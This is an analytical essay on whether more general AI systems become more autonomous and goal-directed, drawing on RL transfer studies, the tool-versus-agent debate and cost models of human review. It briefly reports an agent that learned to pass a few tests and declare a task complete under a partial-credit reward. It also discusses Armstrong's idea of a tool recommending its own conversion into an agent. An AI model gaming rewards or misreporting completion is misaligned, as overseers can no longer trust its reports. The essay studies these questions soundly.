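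Strictly speaking, the bound is uninformative for real agents, because they fail completely at some goals. Richens and colleagues tested whether the result still holds by training agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, later extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state, provided the failure rate is below one half.

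The theorem links a long planning horizon to knowledge of the environment, which is not the same as generality. An agent could reach very deep goals in the 20-state environment and be useless anywhere else. Richens and colleagues also note that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar one, because the agent has to know what causes what. The theorem therefore ties horizon to generality only when the environment is broad. It also does not apply to a system with a single goal, such as a Go program, because it covers only agents that are competent at many goals.

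The theorem doesn't work in reverse either. A language model can learn a great deal about the world from text without pursuing any long-term goal. And the theorem proves that an agent's choices encode a world model, but not that the agent uses this model to plan.

An experiment with a small language model suggests that a better world model helps an agent complete tasks. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) describes training a model to predict what its environment will return after each action, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. The model's success rate in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, rose from 70% to 78%, and most of the gain disappeared when the researchers corrupted the prediction data. In an online shop where the model hadn't trained, success rose from 6% to 11%, which suggests that some of the knowledge carried over, though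 the success rate was still too low to be useful.

### Turning a model into an agent with a loop

A language model by itself only produces text. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the current generation of agents as such models with added scaffolding for reasoning, memory and tool use. Its core is a loop, and in a widely used design called ReAct it works like this:

1. A program sends the model the user's request, for example to find out why a website's contact form has stopped working, along with a list of available tools.
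2. The model writes some reasoning and picks an action, such as opening the error log.
3. The program carries out the action and adds the result to a running record.
4. The program sends the whole record back to the model, which picks the next action.
5. The cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or reaches a limit on the number of turns.

The record is the agent's short-term memory. If it grows too long for the model to read at once, the program can save notes in a file and retrieve them later.

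The loop takes little work to build because the model already does the hard parts, understanding the request and choosing what to do next, and the rest is ordinary software. According to *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a typical agent sends requests to a model that another company hosts in the cloud, so its developer doesn't have to train a model.

Through this mechanism, greater generality also increases autonomy, efficacy and the length of the tasks a system can attempt. But the link isn't necessary, because a developer can give the model read-only tools, require a person's approval before each action, or set a low limit on turns. These are separate settings, and changing them takes about as little work as writing the loop. Whether developers keep them strict depends largely on commercial pressure.

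A loop also can't supply skills that the model lacks. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work by typing commands into a computer. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, averaged only 5.7 out of 100 across four benchmarks when run in a loop without further training. It reached 12.5 after learning from examples of such work, and 19.4 after reinforcement learning as well. The loop gave the model the same autonomy and tools before this training as after it, so autonomy rose well ahead of competence.

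### Does training in one environment carry over to others?

In reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, an agent attempts a task many times, and training makes the actions from successful attempts more likely. Since the reward may come only after dozens of actions, this training should make the agent plan further ahead and give up less easily. Whether it also makes the agent more general depends on how much training in one environment improves the agent's performance in others.

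Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained models in one of five environments and tested them in all five. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Training environment | Score there before | Score there after | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 28.6 | 86.5 | +4.8 |
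| SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) | 31.2 | 46.1 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting items in a game) | 33.6 | 80.9 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 26.6 | 92.0 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | 67.0 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in other environments. The largest transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop, which both involve searching. The WebShop score rose by 18 points because the agent learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search bar. The next three largest transfers were all to BabyAI, which relies little on background knowledge.

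Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that training in one environment often makes an agent worse in others. They prepared an 8-billion-parameter model with examples from three environments, then trained copies of it, each in one of four environments. All twelve scores in the other environments fell, by 4.4 points on average. The preparation may partly explain why these results differ from those of Xi and colleagues, since training in a new environment can erase what a model has just learned about another.

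The losses were smallest after training in SciWorld, a simulated laboratory, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Both require long sequences of actions, and their descriptions contain a lot of information. If this pattern is general, training for longer horizons would preserve breadth better than training on short tasks. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that four environments are too few to establish that. They tested the effect of information directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the descriptions during training. Success in other environments improved in all six comparisons, by 6% to 43%.

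Yao and colleagues report much better transfer. They divided their training tasks into eight domains, including security, data processing and debugging, and trained an agent on only two of them. It did worse than agents trained on more domains, but still improved on data processing and numerical work, neither of which it had trained on.

The researchers think this is because reinforcement learning mostly teaches habits, such as inspecting files first or abandoning a failing approach, and adds few new skills. A classifier that saw only an agent's habits could tell a successful attempt from a failed one 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One that saw which skills the agent used was right about 55% of the time. But when the researchers rewarded agents for checking their work, the agents checked more often without succeeding more often. Only a penalty for repetition clearly helped,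 so some of these habits may be signs of competence rather than causes of it.

The results are compatible if what transfers depends on the interface. All eight of Yao and colleagues' domains use the same kind of command line, so a habit learned in one works in the others. But an agent that moves from a box puzzle to an online shop must handle new observations and actions.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) is a partial exception. Its model predicts how an environment will respond to an action, rather than acting itself. Training on command-line data raised the model's score by 14 points for the command line and by about 12 points each for software engineering and web search, which have different formats. Knowing how environments respond may therefore transfer better than knowing how to act in them.

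Developers can also create breadth by adding environments. When Xi and colleagues next trained their WebShop agent on TextCraft, it scored 82.5 on TextCraft and its shopping score barely changed. *Agent-World* (2026) reports that going from no training environments to almost 2,000 raised the average score on four tests of tool use from 18.4 to 38.5, with smaller gains after the first 500. Breadth gained this way is closer to the "contingent" explanation of general ability than to the "deep" one, because a company that wanted a narrow agent could stop after one environment.

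Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. If Yao and colleagues are right that reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills they already have, a frontier model with far more skills might improve more widely after the same training.

Longer training doesn't always make an agent more persistent either. In one of Yao and colleagues' experiments, the reward gave partial credit for passing some of the tests, and the agent learned to pass a few and then declare the task complete. So this form of training can also lower goal-directedness if the reward is badly designed.

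### Open environments and their exceptions

Acting alone in an open environment may require generality because nobody can list every exception in advance, as Waymo's trouble with improvised roadworks suggested. AlphaGo can choose all its moves alone without knowing anything but Go, because the rules of the game cover every situation that can arise.

Suppose a delivery robot can meet 10,000 kinds of problem, and the $k$-th most common kind occurs $1/k$ times as often as the most common one. If engineers write a fix for each of the 100 most common kinds, the robot can handle 53% of the problems it meets. Another 900 fixes raise this to 76%, and the remaining 24% are spread over 9,000 kinds. At some point, building a system that understands its surroundings in general terms takes less work than writing more fixes. In a warehouse where only the 100 most common kinds can occur, the first 100 fixes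 would cover everything.

Evidence from training supports the distinction. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that more tasks in one fixed environment don't generally prepare an agent for environments with different rules. In an extreme case, Xi and colleagues found that agents trained in BabyAI came to depend on the list of valid actions it provides at every step. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter model's score in the online shop fell from 28.6 to 10.3.

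General models don't yet cope well with unfamiliar environments either. *AutoEnv* (2025) tested seven language models in 36 environments, and they achieved between 12% and 49% of the available reward. Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that when nobody can learn a good model of an environment, no agent can be guaranteed to succeed at long tasks there, so it has to learn some of what it needs while doing the task.

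Raising an agent's autonomy therefore also raises its generality in open environments, but not in bounded ones, and developers can often choose which kind an agent works in. They can confine a robot to a warehouse, give a software agent only three tools, or have the agent stop and call a person when it meets something unfamiliar. Each option has a drawback. For instance, limiting the tools lowers efficacy, and calling a person reduces autonomy.

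### Planning as a by-product of sophistication

A more speculative link concerns systems that nobody meant to be agents. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith defines *agentic planning* as making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. He argues that planning is so useful that it might appear in any system that developers optimise hard enough, even for a task like predicting text, and that the developers might not be able to tell.

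This would link general capability to goal-directedness and planning horizon, but not to autonomy or efficacy, because a system that plans which lines of reasoning to follow when answering a question still leaves the action to its user.

The argument assumes that planning is useful for the task in question. Carlsmith says only that planning "could in principle" arise this way, and that its likelihood depends on how useful it is. He puts more weight on the simpler argument that people will deliberately build planning systems because they are useful. He would find it very reassuring if other systems turned out to do the same tasks equally well.

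He also gives reasons to doubt the premise. In his view, people have often been wrong when they predicted that AI would need an ability because humans use it for the same task. Self-driving cars, for example, managed with little broad understanding of what is going on, though one might have expected driving to require it. Factories benefit from specialised workers, and an economy of specialised AI systems might need fewer planners.

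Carlsmith's discussion of modular systems weakens this reassurance. He imagines automating a chief executive's strategic planning with separate programs. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth splits the chosen plan into tasks. Together the programs pursue higher earnings, though none does so alone. A developer can therefore build a highly goal-directed system from components that are each low on goal-directedness.

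Evidence for the by-product argument is thin. A footnote in Carlsmith's report cites natural selection, which favoured only reproduction yet produced humans, who plan. But it also produced millions of species that seem to survive without much planning. Richens and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built without a planning component may have learned to plan anyway, but developers had trained those agents to reach goals. Today's coding agents are also weak evidence, because their developers train them on multi-step tasks. A fairer test would be to look for planning in models trained only to predict text, and check whether it increases with model size.

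### Small specialised models

Agents don't have to use a general model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* argues that most requests inside an agent are fairly simple, such as filling in a form or choosing between a few tools, and that developers waste money by sending them all to one large general model. It outlines a way to move existing agents to small models. One common technique is *distillation*, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. A developer can train the small model on records of the large model doing one job, leaving out everything else the large model can do.

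In Xi and colleagues' results, a small model trained in a bounded environment sometimes matched a larger one. Before training, their 3-billion-parameter model scored 13 on ALFWorld's household tasks and their 7-billion-parameter model scored 27. After training there, both scored 92. In the online shop, the smaller model scored 88 and the larger 87. The larger model still led by 4 points on SearchQA and 7 on TextCraft.

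The small household agent is an example of dimensions varying independently. It completes multi-step tasks without help, but scores only 22 in the online shop and 24 on SearchQA. These are simulations with clear rules, but in a real kitchen the agent would again have to handle exceptions.

Specialisation can also limit how much an agent gains from later training. Yao and colleagues first trained copies of Qwen3-8B on either a narrow or a diverse set of examples of the same size. The two performed about equally well at first, but the diverse one was clearly better after reinforcement learning. In a related experiment, a larger and more diverse set of examples also made the agent less likely to learn to stop early under the partial-credit reward. The researchers suggest that a model with more skills can solve the training tasks properly, so it relies less on shortcuts. If so, a broader model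 may be easier to make persistent, which would be another link between generality and goal-directedness.

Many proposed designs also keep a general model in reserve. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends small models as the default, with large ones for the hardest cases, such as complex reasoning or safety-critical judgments. This saves money, but it makes the system about as general as its largest model. To keep an agent narrow, a developer would have to send those cases to a person.

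## Does competition turn tools into agents?

Keeping a person available to handle hard cases takes time and money, so a company that does it may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Several writers argue that this competition will turn AI tools into agents, even where developers would prefer to keep them as tools.

The debate goes back to 2012, when Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that even a very advanced AI could remain a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to follow or ignore it. In his account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given a fixed set of data. A tool then explains the result to its user, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation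 from the execution, they can leave out the execution.

Karnofsky answered several objections in advance. If a tool needed more data, it could explain what to collect and why, and people could collect it. They could later skip particular review steps once those had proved reliable. He also considered the objection that people would build agents to outrun their rivals, and replied that such people would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety and should be stopped from launching unsafe agents. So he didn't deny that competition might produce agents. Skipping review steps one at a time could also turn a tool into an agent without anyone deciding to build one.

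### Results instead of advice

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent researcher Gwern argues that people mostly want results. A driver who asks for a route would rather be taken to the destination, and an investor would rather have the profit than a tip that stays good for a few microseconds. On this view, people accept a tool only until someone offers them an agent. Much ordinary software already acts without asking, as when a computer reallocates its memory or a car adjusts its fuel mix.

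One of Gwern's commercial examples is YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning. The new system accounted for how each recommendation would affect what the user watched later, and its lead researcher called the change YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. Both systems chose which videos to recommend, and the main change was a longer planning horizon, so this isn't a clean case of a tool becoming an agent.

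Gwern doubts that Google Maps is a tool. Google presumably tests changes on its users to increase traffic and advertising revenue, and drivers who follow the suggested routes alter the congestion that Google then measures. Google Maps has low autonomy because people still do the driving, but it has considerable efficacy because so many of them follow its routes.

### The human bottleneck

A person who has to approve each step can also slow the whole process down. Gwern explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up only part of a process. If human review takes a share $h$ of the original time, and AI does everything else $s$ times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

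$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}.$$

As $s$ grows, $S$ approaches $1/h$. If review takes half the time, perfect automation of the rest can at most double the speed.

| Review's share of the original time | Speed-up when the rest is 10 times as fast | Speed-up when the rest is instant | Further speed-up from then dropping review, with the rest 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 | 2.1 |
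| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 11 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 91 |

If review takes 10% of a process's time, dropping it before any automation makes the process only 11% faster, which may not be worth the risk. Once AI does the rest ten times as fast, dropping review more than doubles the speed. The speed gained by dropping review therefore grows as the AI improves, even though the reviewer is no slower than before.

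The law assumes that every item has to wait for its review. That fits high-frequency trading, where a late order is worthless. But a company that answers customer emails can hire more reviewers or check only a sample. Review then costs money and delays some replies, but doesn't limit how many emails the company can answer.

Review also prevents losses. If a system makes an error with probability $p$, a reviewer catches a fraction $d$ of errors, and each missed error costs $L$, then a review is worth $p\,d\,L$. With an error rate of 1% and a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, a review is worth 8 dollars when an error costs 1,000 dollars, and 8,000 dollars when it costs a million. A better AI makes fewer errors, so the value of review falls just as the relative time it takes rises. Gwern argues that reviewers also get worse at catching errors, because people who mostly approve what a machine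 proposes lose their skill.

Teams of humans and chess programs went through this whole sequence. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human players mainly picked from moves the program suggested. From about 2007, the humans mostly prepared openings, and teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes just a wrong click.

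Chess is a favourable case for the argument, since the worst a bad move can do is lose a game. Gwern also points out that human error causes most airline accidents and doubts that pilots make flying safer on balance. But accident figures leave out the accidents that pilots prevented, and airlines still employ pilots.

### Do agents learn better than tools?

Gwern argues, more boldly, that agents will be more intelligent than tools as well as faster, because a system learns more efficiently if it can choose its own data, computations and experiments. For example, suppose a system has to find the dose, on a scale from 0 to 1, above which a drug becomes dangerous. Finding it to within 0.001 takes about a thousand tests if the doses are chosen at random. If the system can choose each dose, it can always test the middle of the remaining interval, and ten tests are enough because each one halves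 the interval and $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

Similar choices occur at every level of a neural network. Attention mechanisms select the parts of the input that matter most, and other methods let a network decide how long to compute, which images to request next or how to design another network. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. A model trained only on human games can fail badly in positions that competent players never allow, because those positions are missing from its training data.

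Most of these choices don't raise autonomy or efficacy in use. A network that selects which words to attend to changes nothing outside the computer. AlphaGo explored only in a simulation, and its efficacy is still low. Developers can let a system explore freely during training and then release it as an adviser. Gwern's claim is stronger where learning requires experiments in the physical world, as in drug development. People could still run the experiments the system proposes, but they might become the bottleneck again.

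Gwern also concedes that systems that make these choices are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train, and that some need more data overall. He still expects them to perform better in the end.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputes the link between agency and intelligence. He argues that predicting a fixed dataset is very hard to beat as a way of turning computation into intelligence, and that tools and agents specialise in different work instead of competing. He describes GPT-3.5 as a huge predictor, which took 99.9% of the training computation, plus a light adapter that made it a useful chatbot. Developers have since added much more reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, so the remaining 0.1% probably understates how much further training today's agents need.

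Barak accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them. If he is right about intelligence, turning a tool into an agent may take little extra work, because most of the work is already done. His view weakens the claim that agents learn better, but it gives a company no reason to keep a slow reviewer.

### The "trivial proof"

Gwern offers a short proof that agents can always match tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, so it has every option a tool has and some more. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of strategies open to a tool, $\mathcal{A}$ the larger set open to an agent, and $V$ the value of a strategy, then

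$$\max_{\pi \in \mathcal{A}} V(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi \in \mathcal{T}} V(\pi).$$

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool. Gwern adds that a real agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough horizon for its exploration to be useful. Suppose a tool earns 10 dollars per task. An agent earns 12 dollars on 95% of tasks, but on the other 5% it acts when it should only have advised, and loses 50 dollars. It averages 8.90 dollars per task, so the tool is the better purchase until the agent learns to make this mistake less often.

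The proof also assumes that $V$ includes everything the buyer cares about. A hospital may want a system that *cannot* change a prescription, and an agent that chooses not to is no substitute. The inequality also allows for a tie, so, as Gwern acknowledges, someone could accept the proof and still believe that the best tools are as intelligent as the best agents.

### Would a tool recommend becoming an agent?

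A tool's advice might also turn it into an agent. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong imagines asking a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with its user's resources. These include the AI itself, so for many goals the best plan is to turn it into an agent with that goal. This may not be obvious from the plan, which might be a complicated scheme with this side effect, or one that leads people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

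Some readers object that a system able to devise such a plan is already an agent. That depends on the definition. If agents must carry out actions themselves, a planner that only makes proposals is a tool, even if it has a long planning horizon. It has little autonomy, and it becomes an agent only if the user accepts the plan. Another objection is that a tool instructed to do one thing and stop wouldn't set up a permanent agent. Armstrong replies that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit what the plan contains.

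His weakest step is the claim that the tool is "motivated" to become an agent. A tool can give a plan the highest score without trying to get people to adopt it. A contributor to *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* suggests that a tool would tend to work out its answer separately from how to present it, so it wouldn't word a prediction to help make it come true. But as the contributor made this definition of a tool more specific, they became less confident that most powerful AIs would work this way.

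Armstrong says that his argument holds in a toy example and that the question is how far it generalises. The answer may not matter much in practice, because users can think of turning a tool into an agent on their own. For example, a user who spends all day pasting a chatbot's replies into emails will probably wonder whether the chatbot could send them.

### What long autonomous runs cost

Long unsupervised runs have costs of their own. Agents fail more often on longer tasks, so each success has to pay for more failed attempts, and somebody usually has to check the results. A simple model shows how much this matters. Let $t$ be the length of a task and $T$ the agent's 50% horizon, both in hours of human work, and suppose that the chance of success is

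$$P = 2^{-(t/T)^{\kappa}}.$$

The risk of failure per hour is constant when $\kappa = 1$ and declines as the task goes on when $\kappa$ is below 1. When $\kappa = 0.7$, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is within the range that Kwa and colleagues measured.

An agent that retries until it succeeds needs $1/P$ attempts on average. Suppose each attempt costs $c$ in computing for every hour of human work it replaces, and a person who costs $w$ per hour spends a fraction $r$ of the task's length checking it. Compared with paying a person to do the task, the agent costs

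$$\left(\frac{c}{w} + r\right) 2^{(t/T)^{\kappa}}$$

times as much, so it is the cheaper option as long as this is below 1. The table gives the longest task for which that holds, as a multiple of the agent's 50% horizon. It assumes that a person costs 150 dollars an hour, computing costs 17.60 dollars (80 steps at 22 cents each) and review takes 20% of the task's length.

| What the company pays for | Constant risk ($\kappa = 1$) | Declining risk ($\kappa = 0.7$) |
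|---|---|---|
| Computing and review | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Review, with free computing | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Computing, with no review | 3.1 | 5.0 |

With a horizon of 10 hours and a declining risk, an agent would be cheaper for tasks of up to about 21 hours with review, and about 50 hours without. Dropping the review helps more than free computing, but only if something else detects failures at almost no cost. This favours fields like programming, where automatic tests can do much of the checking.

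The limits are multiples of the horizon, so a company can profitably hand over tasks twice as long whenever the horizon doubles. Rising costs restrict autonomy at any given level of capability, but the limit increases as models improve.

The model probably overstates the case for agents. It treats each retry as an independent chance of success, but GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks on every attempt, and retrying such tasks wastes money. It also assumes that failed attempts do no damage, while a real one might delete a database or pay the wrong supplier.

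Liability makes the company responsible for that damage, and regulation can rule out autonomy however profitable it is, as California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving did. If a rule requires every competitor to keep a reviewer, nobody loses business by having one. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to persist. He isn't surprised by the losses at the trading firm Knight Capital, since he thinks no high-frequency trading firm can stay profitable with many people in the loop, which makes it hard to step in when software goes wrong.

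### RAND's tool world and agent world

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates what an economy would give up by keeping AI as a tool. In the report's Tool World, AI makes human workers and researchers more productive but can't replace them. In its Agent World, AI agents also work and do research by themselves, and output is

$$Y = K^{\alpha}\,\big[A\,(L_H + \omega L_{AI})\big]^{1-\alpha},$$

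where $K$ is capital, $A$ is the level of technology, $L_H$ is the number of human workers, $L_{AI}$ is the number of agents and $\omega$ is how many human workers each agent is worth, from 1 to 10. The exponent $\alpha$, which sets how much capital contributes, is 0.35. Tool World uses the same formula without the agents.

Across 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, the economy grew by an average of 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, compared with 1.8% without AI. By 2045, Agent World's economy was 3.55 times as large on average. A few extreme simulations pull that figure up, however. Median growth in Agent World was 4.6%, and 20 years of growth at that rate instead of 2.0% gives

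$$\left(\frac{1.046}{1.020}\right)^{20} \approx 1.65,$$

so in a typical simulation the agent economy is closer to 65% larger.

Much of the gap is built into the scenarios, because human population growth limits Tool World by definition. Agent World also assumes that developers have solved the safety problems, that workers move to new roles without disruption, and that agents are perfect substitutes for people. Sytsma presents Agent World as an upper bound and notes that studies suggest current AI complements human labour. The results depend most on how many agents a given amount of computing hardware can support, and the values used for this in the simulations differ by a factor of 1,000.

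Tool World did better in about 2% of simulations, when agents were inefficient and short of computing power. Sytsma calculates that it would also be the better choice if avoiding agents had safety benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times 2025 GDP, with the lower figure for the most cautious planner. That is a modest sum if agents carry a serious risk of permanent catastrophe, although the calculation leaves out any growth after 2045.

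The comparison can't isolate the value of autonomy because the scenarios also differ in generality. Tool World has narrow systems, while Agent World has systems that match people across all cognitive work. A scenario with general AI that only gives advice would separate the two effects, but the report doesn't include one. The report also models a single economy, so it measures what society gains from agents, not what a firm gains by dropping human review before its rivals do.

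### From 2020 to late 2026

People have repeatedly tried to turn language models into agents, as Gwern predicted. He lists early examples in the comments on *AGI isn't just a technology*, a post that endorses his argument. In June 2020, someone took only weeks to connect OpenAI's model to a command line and try to make it run by itself. Google's LaMDA and similar models later got access to the live internet, startups such as Adept set out to build agents, and OpenAI gave ChatGPT plugins for browsing the web and running code.

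Gwern was answering a commenter who found that language models had surprisingly little agency for their intelligence. The commenter meant that models respond and then go silent, with no apparent drive to change the world or escape their restrictions. Gwern was mostly describing how people use them. Both can be right, because a system can act with little supervision without pursuing any goals of its own.

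Early attempts to run language models in a loop, such as AutoGPT, worked poorly. By August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent no longer asked for approval of each step by default on several plans. People had wanted agents throughout the six years between the first attempts and that change, so the delay probably came from a lack of capability. That fits the calculation above, in which a reviewer is worth keeping while the AI makes many errors.

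It is harder to tell how much of the change came from competition. Experienced users of Claude Code manually approve fewer steps, but convenience and trust could explain that. A bottleneck can be enough reason to add autonomy. NASA had no competitor to beat, but it gave the Perseverance rover more autonomy because waiting for instructions from Earth wasted time.

Companies that sell agents also still sell tools such as ordinary chatbots, so the claim that tools are an unstable stage looks too strong so far. Claude Code's new default is to have a classifier do most of the review. This removes the bottleneck that Amdahl's law describes without giving up review altogether, but autonomy still rises because a person no longer approves each action.

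### The dimensions that competition raises

Competition most clearly raises autonomy, because removing the need for a person's approval saves time. It often raises efficacy too, since a system that books trips needs access to a payment system, while one that only suggests them doesn't. Companies can still limit efficacy. For example, a trading firm can let a program act alone but restrict which orders it may place and how large they are.

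Competition creates less pressure for generality. A trading program wins by being fast at one task, and breadth would slow it down. Gwern quotes Bostrom's argument that the economy's tasks are too varied and change too quickly for special-purpose software to cover them all. That would favour general systems, but the argument is about the cost of developing software and would apply to tools as much as to agents.

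Competition's effect on planning horizon varies by market, since trading rewards predictions about the next few seconds, while YouTube gained from looking further ahead. *AGI isn’t just a technology* adds that setting sub-goals helps to solve hard problems, so developers have a reason to build systems that do it. Such systems would have longer planning horizons and be more goal-directed, but this applies to tools as well as agents, because an adviser gives better advice if it can break a problem into parts.

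## Do buyers want narrow autonomous agents or general-purpose assistants?

Competition pushes AI products toward autonomy more than toward breadth, although the language models inside them keep getting broader. A product can be much narrower than the model it runs on. Kell (2025), in *2025 was the year of agentic AI. How did we do?*, gives the example of Chat Concierge, an agent that Capital One built for car dealerships. It answers buyers' questions about vehicles and books test drives. Capital One started with this job because it was low-risk but complex enough to learn from.

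In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that this arrangement is common. They interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed agents and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. Of the 20 teams, 17 used proprietary models, mostly the best available at the time, and 14 did no further training on their models. Yet 16 of the 20 agents followed a fixed workflow designed by engineers. One agent, which helps clinicians get insurance approval, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks.

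The teams had practical reasons to choose a general model for a narrow job. Running one cost little compared with the time of the doctors or engineers it helped. Training their own took a lot of work, which they would have to repeat whenever the underlying model changed. New models can also break a working product, so some teams keep old ones running alongside the new. A product therefore doesn't automatically improve when the model's general ability does.

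### The economics of breadth

Suppose a general model costs 3 billion dollars to develop, and a specialised model for one product costs 5 million. If the cost of the general model is split equally among $n$ products, each product's share is $3{,}000{,}000{,}000/n$ dollars, so the general model is cheaper once more than 600 products use it. With 30,000 products, each share is 100,000 dollars.

Real developers do spread their costs widely. Anthropic spent almost 9 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, though that figure doesn't separate training from serving customers. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least 100,000 dollars over the previous 12 months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

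Autonomous products that share a model still have their own costs, because someone has to connect each agent to a company's systems, test it on that company's cases and accept liability for its mistakes. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed builds separate tools and localised dialogue for every client, and others spent months collecting and labelling test data.

To see what this means for a buyer, imagine a company with 21 kinds of task. One produces 100,000 results a year and the other 20 produce 5,000 each. A general assistant needs no special setup, but an employee spends 5 dollars' worth of time checking each result. An autonomous agent needs no checking, but setting it up costs 200,000 dollars for each kind of task. If the AI itself costs the same either way, autonomy pays for itself in the first year only above

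$$\frac{200{,}000}{5} = 40{,}000 \text{ results.}$$

| What the company buys | First-year cost |
|---|---|
| Autonomous agents for all 21 tasks | 4,200,000 dollars |
| A supervised assistant for all 21 tasks | 1,000,000 dollars |
| An agent for the largest task and an assistant for the rest | 700,000 dollars |

The cheapest option is to buy a narrow agent that acts alone and a general assistant that people supervise. Buyers in this case want autonomy and generality in separate products, although both products may run on the same model.

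This depends on the setup cost. If better models and testing methods cut it to $20,000 per task, autonomy would pay off for tasks with more than 4,000 results, and the company would automate all 21 tasks for $420,000. A single agent doing them all would be both general and autonomous. The example leaves out the damage from errors, which would make autonomy less attractive for risky tasks, however many results they produce.

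### How much autonomy companies grant

In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed agents took at most about ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Those step counts aren't far above the AI Agent Index's minimum of three tool calls. Only 60 developers answered this question, so sampling error alone could put the true figure for the 68% anywhere from about 56% to 80%.

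The teams gave three main reasons for limiting the number of steps: the difficulty of the problems, the unpredictability of the agents' plans, and delays. Unpredictability matters more in longer runs because small errors add up.

Delay is less of a constraint than Gwern's argument about slow human reviewers suggests. About two thirds of the deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and teams reported that agents this slow were still ten times faster than people. When work runs in the background, dropping human review adds little speed, but it would still save labour, and 72% of the developers wanted to reduce the hours people spend on tasks.

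Companies had few other ways to catch mistakes. Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no formal set of test tasks, and 74% of the surveyed developers relied on people to judge the outputs. Coding agents were a rare exception, because programmers can compile the code and run tests. A mistake by an AI agent doing insurance work may go unnoticed until a patient's approval is delayed or the company loses money.

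Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, and models have since become much better at long tasks, so the typical number of steps has probably risen. They recruited many respondents through agent-building events and their own professional networks. Amazon, Google, IBM, SAP and other companies funded the work with gifts, and some of the researchers work for IBM or the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Several of these companies sell agents and would hardly benefit from a finding that customers give agents little freedom.

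Consultancies' surveys suggest adoption was still limited at that time. Kell reports that 30% of organisations in a Deloitte survey were exploring agentic AI, but only 11% were using it in production. A McKinsey partner told him that 88% of the companies the firm studies use AI in at least one business function, but only 20% of their AI tools work across functions. Deloitte and McKinsey both sell advice on adopting AI, so they may benefit from both high adoption figures and evidence that companies need help. The McKinsey figures cover all kinds of AI tools, so they are better evidence that companies buy narrow products than that they buy autonomous ones.

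### The work that agent builders target

Agent builders may also concentrate on some occupations because success there is easy to measure. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) used a language model to match tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to US occupations. Most of the benchmarking effort went into computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work for 0.3%, although 88% of management tasks and 70% of legal tasks are digital.

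Wang and colleagues attribute this to convenience, since benchmark builders favour tasks with clear instructions and results that a computer can verify. But benchmarks differ from products, and the deployed agents in *Measuring Agents in Production* covered 26 fields. Developers named finance almost as often as technology.

Wang and colleagues also measure autonomy, but they define it as the most complex task that an agent can finish by itself often enough. If $SR(k)$ is the agent's success rate on tasks with $k$ workflow steps and $H$ is the required rate, then

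$$\text{autonomy} = \max\{k : SR(k) \ge H\}.$$

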